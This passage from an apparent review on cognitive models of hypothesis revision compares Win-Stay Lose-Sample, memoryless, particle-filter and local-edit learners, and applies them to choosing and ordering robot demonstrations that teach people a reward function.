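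The adults changed their guesses roughly as Win-Stay, Lose-Sample predicts, but independent resampling described the children slightly better. Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that the children took the repeated question as a hint that their last answer was wrong. In a third experiment, with 40 other preschoolers, each try involved a new adult who had not heard the earlier guesses, and the children behaved more like the adult participants. The table shows how well each rule predicted when people would switch, after fitting the prior and the activation rates to each group. The log-likelihood measures how probable the actual sequence of answers is under a rule, and a value closer to zero is better.

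| Participants | Correlation: Win-Stay, Lose-Sample | Correlation: independent resampling | Log-likelihood: Win-Stay, Lose-Sample | Log-likelihood: independent resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.81 | 0.58 | −215 | −251 |
| Preschoolers, same adult asking | 0.61 | 0.61 | −217 | −197 |
| Preschoolers, new adult each time | 0.79 | 0.67 | −172 | −200 |

The groups were too small for the differences in correlation to be statistically significant, so the evidence for Win-Stay, Lose-Sample comes mainly from the log-likelihoods. The comparison also leaves out a learner who weighs all three colors and names the most probable one, and such a learner would also rarely switch. For a teacher, the children's reaction to repeated questions may matter as much as how well the model fits, because asking a learner for their current guess can itself change it.

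### A learner who forgets past examples

Restle proposed a similar rule for concept learning in 1962, in which the learner remembers no past examples or guesses. As Trabasso and Bower (1966) explain in *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification*, this learner keeps a guess until it leads to an error, then draws another from the full set, including guesses that have already failed.

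The memoryless learner remembers only the demonstration that has just contradicted its guess. It follows the first two steps of Win-Stay, Lose-Sample, but in the third it draws guesses from the prior until one fits the latest demonstration. After demonstration A the result is the same as before, with a third of the group each at 3, 5 and 7. After demonstration B, the people who held 5 or 7 choose between 1 and 3 at random, because they no longer remember that A ruled out 1. Two thirds of the group end up with the true penalty of 3 and one third with 1. In Restle's original version, where learners don't check the new guess even against the latest demonstration, only 47% would hold 3 after B.

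Restle's rule implies that someone who has made ten errors is no closer to the answer than someone who has made one. Trabasso and Bower tested this with 220 students, who sorted cards into two classes. The cards varied in five ways, including the shape of a figure and the position of a dot. For one group, shape and dot position each gave the correct class on every card, so a student could solve the task by guessing either. For another group, only one of the two was correct at any time. On every second error, the experimenter secretly switched to a rule based on the other attribute that made the student's answer correct, and told the student it was right.

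The students found the switching task much harder than the task in which both attributes were always correct. Their chance of solving it after each error they were told about was 0.135, compared with 0.239 for the other task. A learner without memory should find the two tasks equally easy. Suppose the current rule is about shape and the student draws a guess about the dot. That guess will eventually produce an error, which the experimenter will call correct, and the rule will switch to match the guess. Drawing either attribute therefore leads to the solution, as it does when both are always correct.

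Trabasso and Bower concluded that students remembered and avoided attributes that had failed, which hurt the students when a rejected attribute became the right one. In their revised rule, a student who makes an error compares the current card with the previous one and sets aside any attribute inconsistent with the two correct answers. The attribute becomes available again after a fixed number of further errors. In simulations, setting this number to three or four came closest to the students' results. This learner remembers more than Restle's but much less than Win-Stay, Lose-Sample requires.

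Bonawitz and colleagues also considered learners with short memories. Their main experiments had only four tries, too few to distinguish a learner who remembers every try from one who remembers only the last one, two or three. In an extra test, 20 adults watched the machine turn on eight times with the white block, fail twice and then turn on twice more. A learner who remembers only the last two tries should abandon red after the two failures, but more than 90% of the adults kept saying red. The group's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the predictions of the full posterior, 0.72 with those of redraws from the original prior and 0.05 with those of the two-try memory.

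The adults may even have been more stubborn than the posterior justifies. If we apply Bayes' rule to the activation rates they had seen and the preferences Bonawitz and colleagues measured (17% red, 75% green and 8% blue), red has a probability of only about 60% after the two failures. Win-Stay, Lose-Sample also predicts that about 60% of the group would guess red. People may hold on to a well-supported guess more firmly than any of these rules predicts.

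### Carrying several guesses at once

A learner might also keep a few guesses in mind and shift trust among them, which a particle filter can represent. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), whose simulated learner tries keys on boxes, uses a typical version:

1. Draw $N$ guesses from the prior and give each a weight of $1/N$.
2. After each demonstration, multiply each weight by the likelihood of the demonstration under that guess, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
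3. Compute the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of guess $i$. It equals $N$ when all weights are equal and 1 when one guess has all the weight.
4. If this number falls below $N/2$, draw $N$ guesses from the current set in proportion to their weights, then add variety with new draws from a separate distribution of proposed guesses.

The weights summarize past demonstrations, so the learner can make predictions without remembering each one. But it needs some record of the evidence to judge new guesses. Without new guesses, the learner can never recover a possibility that was missing from the first draw. In the mud example, a first draw of $N$ guesses omits the true penalty of 3 with probability $(3/4)^N$, which is 56% for two guesses, 32% for four and 0.3% for twenty.

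If a learner's four guesses are 1, 5, 5 and 7, demonstration A eliminates the 1 and demonstration B eliminates the 5s and the 7. Lee and colleagues use a particle filter to track what a person may believe while a robot teaches them, and they reset the filter when the total weight falls below a threshold. The computer agent in *Language and Experience* (2025), which learns the rules of simple games, holds 20 guesses and changes them one rule at a time. With 10 guesses, it sometimes failed to find a good theory in time to survive. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) treats the number of guesses as a limit on the learner's computing power, and the learner approaches exact Bayesian inference as that number grows.

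The standard filter doesn't work for a learner with only one guess. The guess's rescaled weight is always 1, so the effective sample size is also always 1 and the learner never redraws. The learner therefore needs another way to change the guess, such as the redraw in Win-Stay, Lose-Sample.

Daw and Courville found a different solution in *The pigeon as particle filter*, which models how animals learn that a signal predicts food. Gallistel and colleagues had shown in 2004 that individual pigeons often begin pecking at the signal suddenly, sometimes within a single trial, and that their pecking rate keeps fluctuating afterwards. Averaged over many pigeons, the rate rises smoothly, as if each bird gradually became more certain.

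In Daw and Courville's model, each animal holds one number for how much food the signal predicts and treats it as certain. The animal assumes that the true number drifts slowly and occasionally jumps to a new value. After each trial, it draws its next number from the distribution that follows from the old number, the latest outcome and these assumptions. If the outcome is far from what the animal expected, it will probably infer a jump and draw a number close to what it has just seen. Most simulated animals learned abruptly, and the spread of their learning times closely matched that in the pigeon data. When Daw and Courville removed the jumps, individual learning became smooth and the group learned more slowly.

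Sudden changes in individual learners can average into a smooth curve for the group. Suppose each learner has a 10% chance of finding the answer on each trial and never forgets it once found. After 5 trials 41% of the group will know it, after 10 trials 65% and after 20 trials 88%. The group's curve rises gradually, even though each learner goes from not knowing the answer to knowing it in a single trial.

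A group can also appear to revise old conclusions that no individual has reconsidered. In backward blocking, people first learn that a light and a tone together predict food, then that the tone alone predicts it, and they come to expect less food from the light. This had seemed to require each person to remember how their beliefs about the light and the tone depended on each other. Daw and Courville produced the effect with simulated learners who each held only one pair of numbers, one for the light and one for the tone. Learners who had attributed most of the food to the light predicted too little when the tone appeared alone, so they were the most likely to draw new numbers, and the group's average for the light fell.

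Something similar happens with mud. After demonstration A, a group following Win-Stay, Lose-Sample has an average guess of 5, and after B the average is 3. A third of the people kept their guess, a third lowered it by 2 and a third lowered it by 4. A teacher who sees only the average could think everyone lowered their guess by 2, and would not know that some learners needed B much more than others.

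Daw and Courville chose a single guess to make their point in its most extreme form. They think a learner who never tracked uncertainty would do badly, and they expect models with a few guesses to be more realistic.

### Mending the current guess

So far, a learner whose guess fails may switch to any other guess that fits the remembered evidence. Some evidence suggests that people search more narrowly. Schlag-Rey and Suppes, in *Higher-order dimensions in concept identification*, suggested that people draw their next hypothesis from a subset of related ones. Bramley and colleagues go further and propose that people start from their current belief and change it piece by piece. Their title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one plank at a time.

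Their participants had to work out which parts of a device caused which others to switch on, and drew their answer as a network of arrows. Three parts allow 25 possible networks, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281, so weighing them all soon becomes impossible. The rule works as follows:

1. Hold one network, along with the evidence collected since it last changed.
2. Add the latest result to that evidence. Then pick one pair of parts and redraw the link between them (an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or none), with probabilities that depend on the stored evidence and on the rest of the network.
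3. Repeat the redraw for a small random number of steps, which may be zero.
4. Take the result as the new guess. If it differs from the old one, forget the stored evidence.

The learner may reconsider a link after any result, even one that doesn't contradict the current guess. One parameter sets how strongly the learner prefers the most probable state of each link, and another sets the average number of steps. In each of three experiments, the median participant's best-fitting average was between one and two steps. A learner who strongly prefers the most probable state can get stuck when changing any one link would make the fit worse, even if changing two together would improve it.

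The rule needs some adaptation for a robot's reward. If the reward has several features, a natural local edit is to change only one weight. If the weight on mud is the only unknown, redrawing it would replace the entire guess, so a local edit has to be a small change to that weight. In the simplest version, the local-edit learner keeps its current guess if that guess fits the latest demonstration. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest guess that fits all the demonstrations since it last changed its guess.

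After demonstration A, everyone who held 1 moves to 3. Half the group now holds 3, a quarter holds 5, and a quarter holds 7, so the shares no longer match the posterior. After B, the people at 5 and 7 move down to 3, and everyone has the right answer. They would have stopped there even if they had forgotten A, because 3 is the first number on the way down that fits B. Bramley and colleagues make the same point about networks, that the current guess reflects some of the evidence the learner no longer remembers.

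To test the rule, Bramley and colleagues asked 120 people online to redraw the whole network after every test, without showing them their previous drawing. Small changes were the most common, and larger ones were steadily rarer. Win-Stay, Lose-Sample predicts a similar average change but a different pattern, with many people changing nothing and a second cluster making large jumps. People who scored above chance made smaller changes, so careless answers probably account for some of the large jumps. In another experiment, with 111 undergraduates, the average change grew from 0.73 to 1.0 links when the previous drawing disappeared between tests, presumably because people who forgot their guess had less to build on.

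Bramley and colleagues then fitted six models to each of 370 people, including participants from an earlier study. The local-edit rule had the best total score, but Win-Stay, Lose-Sample best described the most people, 102 compared with 85 for the local-edit rule. Another 80 were closest to a simple habit of drawing an arrow from whatever they had switched on to whatever lit up. Only 28 were closest to a learner who weighs every network.

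The count of 85 participants for the local-edit rule may be too low. When Bramley and colleagues simulated people who followed this rule, their method often misclassified them as making random small edits, the description that best fit 70 real participants. The method almost always classified simulated followers of Win-Stay, Lose-Sample correctly. The results suggest that different people use different rules, so a teacher should probably not rely on one rule for everyone.

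### Telling the four rules apart

A teacher can distinguish most of these learners by asking for their guess about mud before demonstration A, after A and after B. Out of 40 people with evenly spread first guesses, about ten will start at 1 and have to change after A. All ten move to 3 under the local-edit rule, but only three or four do under Win-Stay, Lose-Sample or the memoryless rule. Demonstration B separates those two rules, because half of the memoryless learners who held 5 or 7 move to 1, which A had already ruled out, and nobody following Win-Stay, Lose-Sample does.

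A learner with several guesses is harder to recognize from a single number. The teacher can ask some people to list every penalty they consider plausible before they see B, then check whether their next guess is on the list. The question might make them think of penalties they would otherwise have ignored, so it is best to ask a separate group. It would also help to have a different person ask each time, as in the third block experiment.

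| Rule | What the learner remembers | What triggers a change | Where the next guess comes from | Observation that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-Stay, Lose-Sample | One guess and all past demonstrations | A demonstration the guess fails to predict, or predicts only weakly | The posterior given everything seen | New guesses may be far from the old one but still fit earlier demonstrations |
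| Memoryless learner | One guess and the latest demonstration | A demonstration that contradicts the guess | The prior, limited to guesses that fit the latest demonstration | People return to guesses that earlier demonstrations ruled out |
| Particle filter with few guesses | A few weighted guesses | Any demonstration that some of the guesses predict better than others | Usually the guesses already in mind | People name several possibilities beforehand and switch to one of them |
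| Local-edit learner | One guess and the demonstrations since it last changed | A poor fit to those demonstrations | The nearest guess that fits them | People who start from different guesses move to different new ones, each close to the old |

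## Choosing which demonstrations to show

Suppose a company wants one set of demonstrations for everyone who will work near its delivery robot. Nobody will ask the viewers what they conclude, so the teacher has to choose the set without knowing anyone's current guess. If viewers who hold one guess at a time follow Win-Stay, Lose-Sample exactly, the best set for getting them to the true reward is the same as for viewers who weigh all the guesses together.

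### Why the best set is often the same

This follows from the theorem of Bonawitz and colleagues that the shares in such a group match the posterior. For a set of demonstrations $S$ and the true reward $w^*$,

$$\text{share of learners holding } w^* \text{ after } S \;=\; P(w^* \mid S).$$

A teacher of single-guess learners wants the set of demonstrations that maximizes the left side, while the usual method maximizes the right side. The two sides are equal for every set, so the same set is best for both. In the mud example, a teacher using either method would start with demonstration B and then add A.

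The same is true if the teacher cares how wrong the guesses are. If guess $g$ leads to regret $r(g)$ in a test environment, the group's average regret is $\sum_g P(g \mid S)\, r(g)$, which depends only on the posterior.

The result holds only if people's first guesses follow the prior that the teacher assumes, and this can matter more than how many guesses they hold. Suppose 70% of viewers first guess that the penalty for mud is 1, and 10% start with each of the other guesses. A brings a third of the group to the true penalty and B only an eighth, so A becomes the better choice for both kinds of learner. Bonawitz and colleagues estimated their participants' prior from predictions the participants made before seeing any evidence. A company could do the same with a small pilot group.

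The equality fails for learners who move to the nearest guess that fits. In a third demonstration, C, the robot crosses the mud when the detour would add 6 steps. C rules out only the guess of 7, and A rules out only 1, so both raise the posterior probability of the true penalty by the same amount. But in a group of local-edit learners, half hold the true penalty of 3 after A, while only a quarter do after C, because the people who held 7 move to 5. For these learners, a demonstration is most useful when the limit it sets is close to the true value.

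### Predicting from one guess

The theorem describes which guess people hold, but a worker near the robot needs to predict its path. After seeing only A, every full-posterior learner wrongly expects the robot to take a 4-step detour. A third of single-guess learners hold the guess 3, and they correctly predict that the robot will cross.

This difference can change which demonstration is best. Suppose a person is tested on what the robot will do when the detour adds 2, 4 or 6 steps. The table gives the expected number of correct answers out of three, with a tie between two paths counting as half.

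| Demonstrations shown | Guesses that remain | Full-posterior learner who picks the likelier path | Single-guess learners, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| A | 3, 5, 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 1, 3, 5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| A and B | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With time for only one demonstration, the teacher should show C to full-posterior learners and B to single-guess learners. C leaves three guesses with the true penalty in the middle, so at least two of them give the right path on every question. A full-posterior learner can therefore answer every question correctly while giving the true penalty a probability of only one third. Single-guess learners don't get this benefit, because each predicts from only one guess. After C, two thirds of them hold a wrong guess and answer one question incorrectly.

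The difference disappears once the demonstrations rule out every guess except the true one. It also disappears if full-posterior learners choose each path with the probability they assign to it, instead of always picking the likelier one, because their average score then matches that of single-guess learners. The difference should matter most when the reward has many features, because a teacher may have to stop long before the learner could identify every weight.

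### Showing two limits in one scene

A full-posterior learner gets the same information from A and B whether they come separately or together, but a memoryless learner does not. When B follows A, a third of the group ends up at guess 1, which A had ruled out.

The teacher can avoid this loss by building one environment that contains both choices. The robot first reaches a patch of mud with a detour that adds 2 steps, then another patch with a detour that adds 4. Each straight stretch takes 4 steps, as before. The table shows the total penalty of every path under each guess.

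| Path | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 (true) | Mud costs 5 | Mud costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross both patches | **10** | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Detour at the first, cross the second | 11 | **13** | 15 | 17 |
| Cross the first, detour at the second | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Detour at both | 14 | 14 | **14** | **14** |

The robot detours around the first patch of mud and crosses the second, which is the best path only if the penalty for mud is 3. Any learner with a different guess finds that it doesn't fit the whole path and draws new guesses until one does. Only 3 fits, so this one demonstration leads all the memoryless learners to the true penalty.

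A combined scene gives the viewer more to take in at once. Someone who notices only the detour learns no more from the combined scene than from A. Suppose a fraction $c$ of viewers notice both choices and the rest notice only the detour. The share who end up at 3 is $c + (1-c)/3$, which is larger than the two thirds from separate demonstrations only if $c$ is above one half. If people sometimes remember A, separate demonstrations bring more than two thirds of them to 3, and $c$ has to be higher still for the combined scene to be worth using.

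Lee and colleagues do the opposite and convey one limit at a time, to keep each demonstration from being too easy or too hard for the learner. This makes sense if people remember the first limit when they see the second. Some evidence from other tasks suggests that the choice of demonstrations should account for memory. Huang and colleagues cite work by Patil and colleagues, who improved human learning by choosing examples for a learner who recalls only a limited number of them. Showing the end of A beside B might be a reasonable compromise, since the viewer could study the choices separately without having to remember the first.

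Knowing a learner's current guess also changes which demonstrations to show. Someone who guesses 7 needs to see B, but someone who already guesses 3 needs neither demonstration.

### Teaching people to classify images

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, designed a method for choosing examples to teach a learner who holds one hypothesis at a time. They wanted to train online workers to sort images, for instance into butterflies and moths. A worker sees an image, guesses its class and then learns the right answer. In their model, a hypothesis $h$ is a rule that assigns a number $h(x)$ to each image $x$. The sign of the number gives the class, and its size gives the confidence in that class.

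The learner draws a first rule from the prior $P_0$ and, as in Win-Stay, Lose-Sample, draws another only after an error. If $S$ is the set of examples so far, the probability of drawing rule $h$ is

$$P(h \mid S) \;\propto\; P_0(h) \prod_{x \in S,\; h \text{ wrong on } x} \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha |h(x)|}}.$$

Each error at least halves a rule's weight before rescaling, and a confident error reduces it much more. $\alpha$ sets how harshly the learner treats errors. When $\alpha$ is very large, the learner never returns to a contradicted rule and is as strict as the one in the mud example.

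The teacher wants the smallest set of examples that brings the learners' expected error down to a tolerated level $\epsilon$:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid S)\,\text{err}(h) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\text{err}(h)$ is the share of the teaching images that rule $h$ gets wrong. Singla and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. They therefore work with a simpler quantity. Let $Q(h \mid S)$ be the weight of rule $h$ before rescaling, that is, the prior multiplied by the factors for its errors. Then

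$$F(S) = \sum_h \big[P_0(h) - Q(h \mid S)\big]\,\text{err}(h)$$

measures how much weight the examples have taken away from wrong rules, counting a rule more if it makes more mistakes. Their program adds whichever example raises $F$ most, then repeats. Its name is STRICT, an acronym, although it normally assumes a lenient learner. An example never adds more to $F$ late in the process than it would have added earlier. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and it ensures that choosing one example at a time cannot go badly wrong.

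In the mud example, suppose the teacher of a strict learner has four environments, with detours of 2, 4, 6 and 8 extra steps. The guesses 1 and 5 each mispredict one of the four paths, and 7 mispredicts two. A removes the guess of 1 and so adds $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$ to $F$. C also removes a single guess, 7, but adds $\tfrac2{16}$ because 7 mispredicts twice as many paths and so has more weight. B removes both 5 and 7 and adds $\tfrac3{16}$, so the program picks it first. C then has nothing left to remove, so the program picks A next.

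Singla and colleagues guarantee that STRICT will reach the tolerated error with at most

$$n \,\log\frac{1}{p\,\epsilon}$$

examples, where $p$ is the prior probability of the true rule and $n$ is the size of the smallest set that achieves a much lower error, $p\epsilon/2$. With 339 equally likely rules and a tolerated error of 10%, the logarithm is about 8. The program might then need eight times as many examples as the best possible set for an error of 0.015%. This is a loose limit, and it says little about how many examples a real group will need.

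The analysis also relies on the claim that the share of learners holding each rule always equals $P(h \mid S)$. This is not quite right for a lenient learner. Suppose a contradicted guess keeps a tenth of its weight. After demonstration A, the formula puts 3.2% of the group at the guess of 1. In the model, however, the quarter of the group who held 1 must all draw again, and only 3.2% of them draw 1, so the actual share is 0.8%. The claim is exact when $\alpha$ is infinitely large, or when learners sometimes stay with a contradicted guess, as in the probabilistic version of Win-Stay, Lose-Sample.

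STRICT chooses its examples from the posterior alone, so it would choose the same ones for a full-posterior learner with the same tolerance for errors. The experiments therefore test whether assuming a lenient learner helps, but they cannot show whether workers held one rule or many.

Singla and colleagues ran three experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, workers sorted drawings of two invented insect species that differed in the relative size of the head and in how strongly its color stood out. The second used photographs of butterflies and moths, and the researchers inferred the candidate rules from the answers of 60 other workers. In the third, workers had to tell an endangered woodpecker from two similar species, and the 339 candidate rules used features such as crown color and belly pattern. After training, workers classified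 10 new images in the first two tasks and 16 in the third, without feedback. Singla and colleagues compared STRICT with no teaching, with random examples and with an older method that assumes a strict learner.

| Task | Workers | STRICT against no teaching | Against the strict-learner method | Against random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented insects | 780 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.05 |
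| Butterflies and moths | 300 | p = 0.01 | not reported | not reported |
| Woodpeckers | 520 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.002 | p = 0.07 |

Teaching clearly helped, but the evidence that STRICT chose better examples than the other methods is weaker. The tests compared the average scores of groups with the same amount of training, and there were few such groups. The insect task had 13 groups of 60 workers, presumably one without teaching and four for each method, each with a different length of training. STRICT's advantage over the strict-learner method may also come partly from the order of the images. STRICT moved from easy images to harder ones, while the strict-learner method began with hard images and, once it wrongly classified the worker as having learned the rule, continued with random ones.

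In practice, the teacher doesn't know how lenient the learners are. In simulations with the insect task, assuming any value of $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 worked about as well as knowing the true value. A rough estimate would probably also be enough for teaching people about a robot, though the method would have to use reward functions as the candidate rules and mispredicted paths as the errors.

### Teaching people a car's driving style

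The study by Huang and colleagues is a more direct test, since its participants had to learn a reward function. They watched a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway with one other car. The true reward did not put much weight on keeping a distance from the other car. Of the 21,216 possible environments, two thirds involved no interaction with the other car. The rest were of three types, each with two possible strategies. When merging, the car could go ahead of the other car or behind it; with a car in front, it could pass or stay behind; and with a tailgater behind, it could change lanes or speed up.

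Huang and colleagues chose demonstrations for six models of the learner. All six are full-posterior learners. The exact model is the strict one, and the five approximate models compare the observed path with the one that the guess predicts, using one of three measures:

- the difference in reward under the guess
- the average physical distance between the two paths
- whether the paths follow the same strategy, such as merging behind the other car.

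With the first two measures, a learner can either drop a guess when the difference is above a threshold or lower its probability more for larger differences. With the third, the two options are equivalent, so there are five models rather than six.

The program chose a single demonstration for the exact model. In that environment, each of the 1,000 candidate rewards led to at least a slightly different path, so a learner with perfect perception could have identified the true reward immediately. The program chose more demonstrations for the approximate models.

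Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 161 after an attention check. Each person saw the demonstrations chosen for one model, then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new environments and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each answer's score was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong. People who saw the demonstrations chosen for the model that measures physical distance and drops guesses beyond a threshold did best, scoring significantly higher than people who saw the single demonstration for the exact model (p = 0.025).

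Huang and colleagues had picked this model because it performed best of the five, and the p-value isn't corrected for that. Multiplying it by five, a common but cautious correction, gives 0.125. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The advantage doesn't seem to come simply from showing more demonstrations, since their number had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03).

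Another 33 people, 28 of whom passed the attention check, watched the car in eight randomly chosen environments. The best model's demonstrations led to higher scores than these random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The single demonstration for the exact model appeared to be worse than the random ones, so planning demonstrations for a perfect learner may be worse than choosing them at random.

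### Seeing one strategy without its opposite

People did well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy in that type of environment, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, someone who had watched the car merge ahead of another car tended to expect it to merge ahead every time. Huang and colleagues gave each test question a score equal to the number of demonstrations of the right strategy. If there were none, the score was minus the number of demonstrations of the opposite strategy. This score correlated strongly with performance (r = 0.83). They devised the score after seeing the pattern, so the correlation probably overstates how well the score would predict new results.

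Huang and colleagues then changed the program to add a demonstration of each missing strategy once no other example would noticeably raise the probability of the true reward. Of the new study's 63 participants, 53 passed the attention check. With full coverage of the strategies, the best model's demonstrations beat the random ones (p = 0.049), but showing one random environment for each strategy did not (p = 0.159). They also report a marginal overall benefit of coverage (p = 0.07), but the F statistic they give for it, 1.82, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18. They acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

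Holding one guess at a time would explain why an incomplete set of demonstrations can leave people with worse predictions than no demonstrations. Before any demonstration, half of the single-guess learners in the mud example correctly predict that the robot will cross when the detour adds 4 steps. After A, only a third do, because A rules out a guess that happened to give the right answer. However, full-posterior learners would show the same effect even more strongly, since they start out undecided between the two paths and all predict the wrong one after A. The driving result is therefore compatible with single guesses but is not evidence for them. Confidence ratings might have helped distinguish the two kinds of learner, since people who hold one guess should be very sure of their wrong answers, but the published averages combine confidence and accuracy in one score.

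Huang and colleagues offer other explanations. People may copy what the car did in similar situations without thinking about its reward, or they may infer a reward from a richer set of features than the model has. They may also reason in two stages, first deciding which strategy the car will follow and then choosing a likely path within it. In that case, they would need to see an example of a strategy before they considered it.

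In the 2019 journal version of the study, Huang and colleagues proposed a stronger model of the learner. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, describes it in detail. The learner judges a path in a new environment in two ways, by the rewards that still seem possible and by its resemblance to earlier demonstrations in the same type of environment, and trusts whichever judgment is lower:

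$$P(\text{path}) \;\propto\; \min\big(P_{\text{reward}}(\text{path}),\; P_{\text{resemblance}}(\text{path})\big).$$

A path has a resemblance of zero if it follows a strategy the learner has never seen in that type of environment. After demonstration A, the learner has only seen the robot take a detour, so they would not expect it to cross mud even if their guess about the penalty were correct.

The models based on reward alone correlated with participants' confidence in each path at 0.34 to 0.40, and resemblance alone correlated at 0.40. Combining resemblance with each reward model gave correlations of 0.40 to 0.61. This suggests that people use both kinds of reasoning. But the idea of adding resemblance came from the same data Huang used to test it, and she did not use the combined model to choose demonstrations for new participants.

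The results are a good reason to show both strategies, but coverage alone is not enough. A teacher could pair A with an environment where the detour adds 8 steps and the robot crosses. Viewers would see one detour and one crossing, but the crossing would not rule anything out, and most people would still expect a detour of 4 steps. Showing A and B covers both strategies and also identifies the penalty. Random demonstrations with full coverage did not beat the random baseline, which fits this reasoning, but with so few participants it could also be chance.

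Huang's simulations show two further risks of choosing demonstrations in advance. The first is that the learner may ignore a feature the car considers, such as acceleration. Teaching was much less effective for these learners. In half of the chosen environments, the car's path differed from the best path under the correct trade-offs between the remaining features, so a strict learner would reject the guess the teacher wanted to convey. Considering extra features did no comparable harm. The second risk is overestimating how readily people drop a guess. Simulated learners who were twice as reluctant as the teacher had assumed learned almost nothing. Those who were half as reluctant generally did well with the demonstrations chosen for the approximate models that compare rewards or physical distances. It is therefore safer to plan for someone who needs strong evidence before dropping a guess.

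### Robots and single-guess learners

No published study seems to choose a robot's demonstrations for a learner who holds a single guess. The method of Lee and colleagues comes close in one respect. Their program selects a few widely separated guesses from a particle filter. For each one, it works out which path someone holding it would expect, then looks for a demonstration that differs from that path in an informative way. The same calculation would suit a group of single-guess learners, because the share of the group holding each guess would match the posterior that the filter approximates. Narayan showed every participant a fixed set of demonstrations that Lee and colleagues had generated with this filter, partly to target misconceptions common among learners.

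A study that compared the best set for single-guess learners with the best set for full-posterior learners might find no difference, because the two sets are often identical. Comparing the combined scene with separate showings of A and B would tell the researcher more about memory. If viewers notice both choices, memoryless learners should do better with the combined scene, while full-posterior learners and people who follow Win-Stay, Lose-Sample should do equally well either way. To tell the last two groups apart, the researcher could show some people only B and others only C, then ask about detours of 2, 4 and 6 steps. Full-posterior learners who pick the likelier path should do better after C, and people who follow Win-Stay, Lose-Sample should do slightly better after B.

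## Deciding the order of demonstrations

A company that has chosen demonstrations A and B for its delivery robot still has to decide which to show first. The order does not affect the final result for full-posterior learners or, on average, for a group that follows Win-Stay, Lose-Sample exactly. It matters for these learners only if some leave early, in which case B should come first because it is more informative.

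Order can change the final result when people forget earlier demonstrations, keep only a few guesses in mind, or build each new guess from the last one.

### Which mistakes remain

When a memoryless learner drops a guess, they check the next one only against the latest demonstration. The table shows what happens to a large group of such learners under both orders, when a quarter of the group starts at each of the guesses 1, 3, 5 and 7.

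| Order | After the first demonstration | After the second demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1/3 each at 3, 5 and 7 | 2/3 at 3, 1/3 at 1 |
| B, then A | 1/2 each at 1 and 3 | 2/3 at 3, 1/6 at 5, 1/6 at 7 |

Both orders bring two thirds of the group to the true penalty, and this is not a coincidence. To end up wrong, a learner has to miss the true penalty twice, once after each demonstration. The chance of missing it is 2/3 with A and 1/2 with B, and the product is 1/3 in either order. In general, if two demonstrations together leave only the true guess, the share of memoryless learners who reach it is

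$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{p}{P_A}\right)\left(1 - \frac{p}{P_B}\right),$$

where $p$ is the prior probability of the true guess and $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the combined prior probabilities of the guesses that fit A and B. Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged.

The order does affect which mistake people make, though. Everyone who is wrong after seeing A then B underestimates the penalty for mud, while everyone who is wrong after B then A overestimates it. A teacher can therefore choose the order that leads to the less harmful error.

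Suppose the people near the robot will see it face detours of 2, 4 and 6 extra steps equally often. Someone who holds 1 predicts that the robot will cross the mud when the detour adds 2 steps, which would earn 1 point less than its real path. Someone who holds 5 also loses 1 point, at the 4-step detour. Someone who holds 7 loses 1 point there and 3 more at the 6-step detour. Averaged over the group, the regret per prediction is 0.11 points after A then B and 0.28 after B then A, so A should come first. The answer changes if short detours are much more common. With $f_2$, $f_4$ and $f_6$ as the frequencies of the three detours, B should come first when

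$$f_2 > f_4 + 1.5 f_6.$$

Regret doesn't measure every kind of harm. A worker who overestimates the robot's penalty for mud may stand in the mud, confident that the robot will stay away. A memoryless learner's final guess always fits the last demonstration, so that demonstration should rule out the most dangerous mistake. If the most dangerous mistake is overestimating the mud penalty, the company should end with B.

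With three demonstrations, the order can also change how many people are right. Suppose the teacher adds demonstration C, which rules out only the guess of 7. The orders C, A, B and B, A, C each bring 72% of memoryless learners to the true penalty, compared with 67% for the other four orders. In two of those four, C comes directly after B, where it contradicts nobody's guess and so has no effect. Reversing a sequence never changes the share of people who are right in this example.

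### When the next guess starts from the last

Local-edit learners all reach 3 after A then B, and they also do so after B then A.

This works because the guesses lie on a line. Each demonstration sets a lower or an upper limit on the penalty, and a learner who breaks a limit moves only as far as the nearest guess it allows. If $L$ is the lowest guess that the demonstrations together allow and $U$ the highest, then a learner who starts at $g$ ends at

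$$\min\big(\max(g, L),\, U\big).$$

Because the true penalty lies between $L$ and $U$, the learner never overshoots one limit while correcting for the other, so the order of the demonstrations has no effect.

With two features, the guesses no longer lie on a line. Suppose the true penalties are 5 for mud and 3 for sand, and a learner starts by guessing 1 for mud and 3 for sand. In one demonstration, the robot takes a 4-step detour around mud, so the penalty for mud must be at least 4. In another, it takes a 6-step detour around a patch of mud and a patch of sand, so the two penalties must add up to at least 6. A learner who sees the mud demonstration first raises the penalty for mud to 4. The second demonstration then fits the learner's guess, so the learner keeps the correct penalty for sand.

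In the reverse order, the learner sees the 6-step detour first and can explain it by raising either penalty by 2. If half of the learners raise the mud penalty and half raise the sand penalty, the second half end up with a sand penalty of 5. The mud demonstration that follows corrects their guess about mud but gives them no reason to reconsider the sand penalty. For this kind of learner, a demonstration about one feature should come before one that mixes several.

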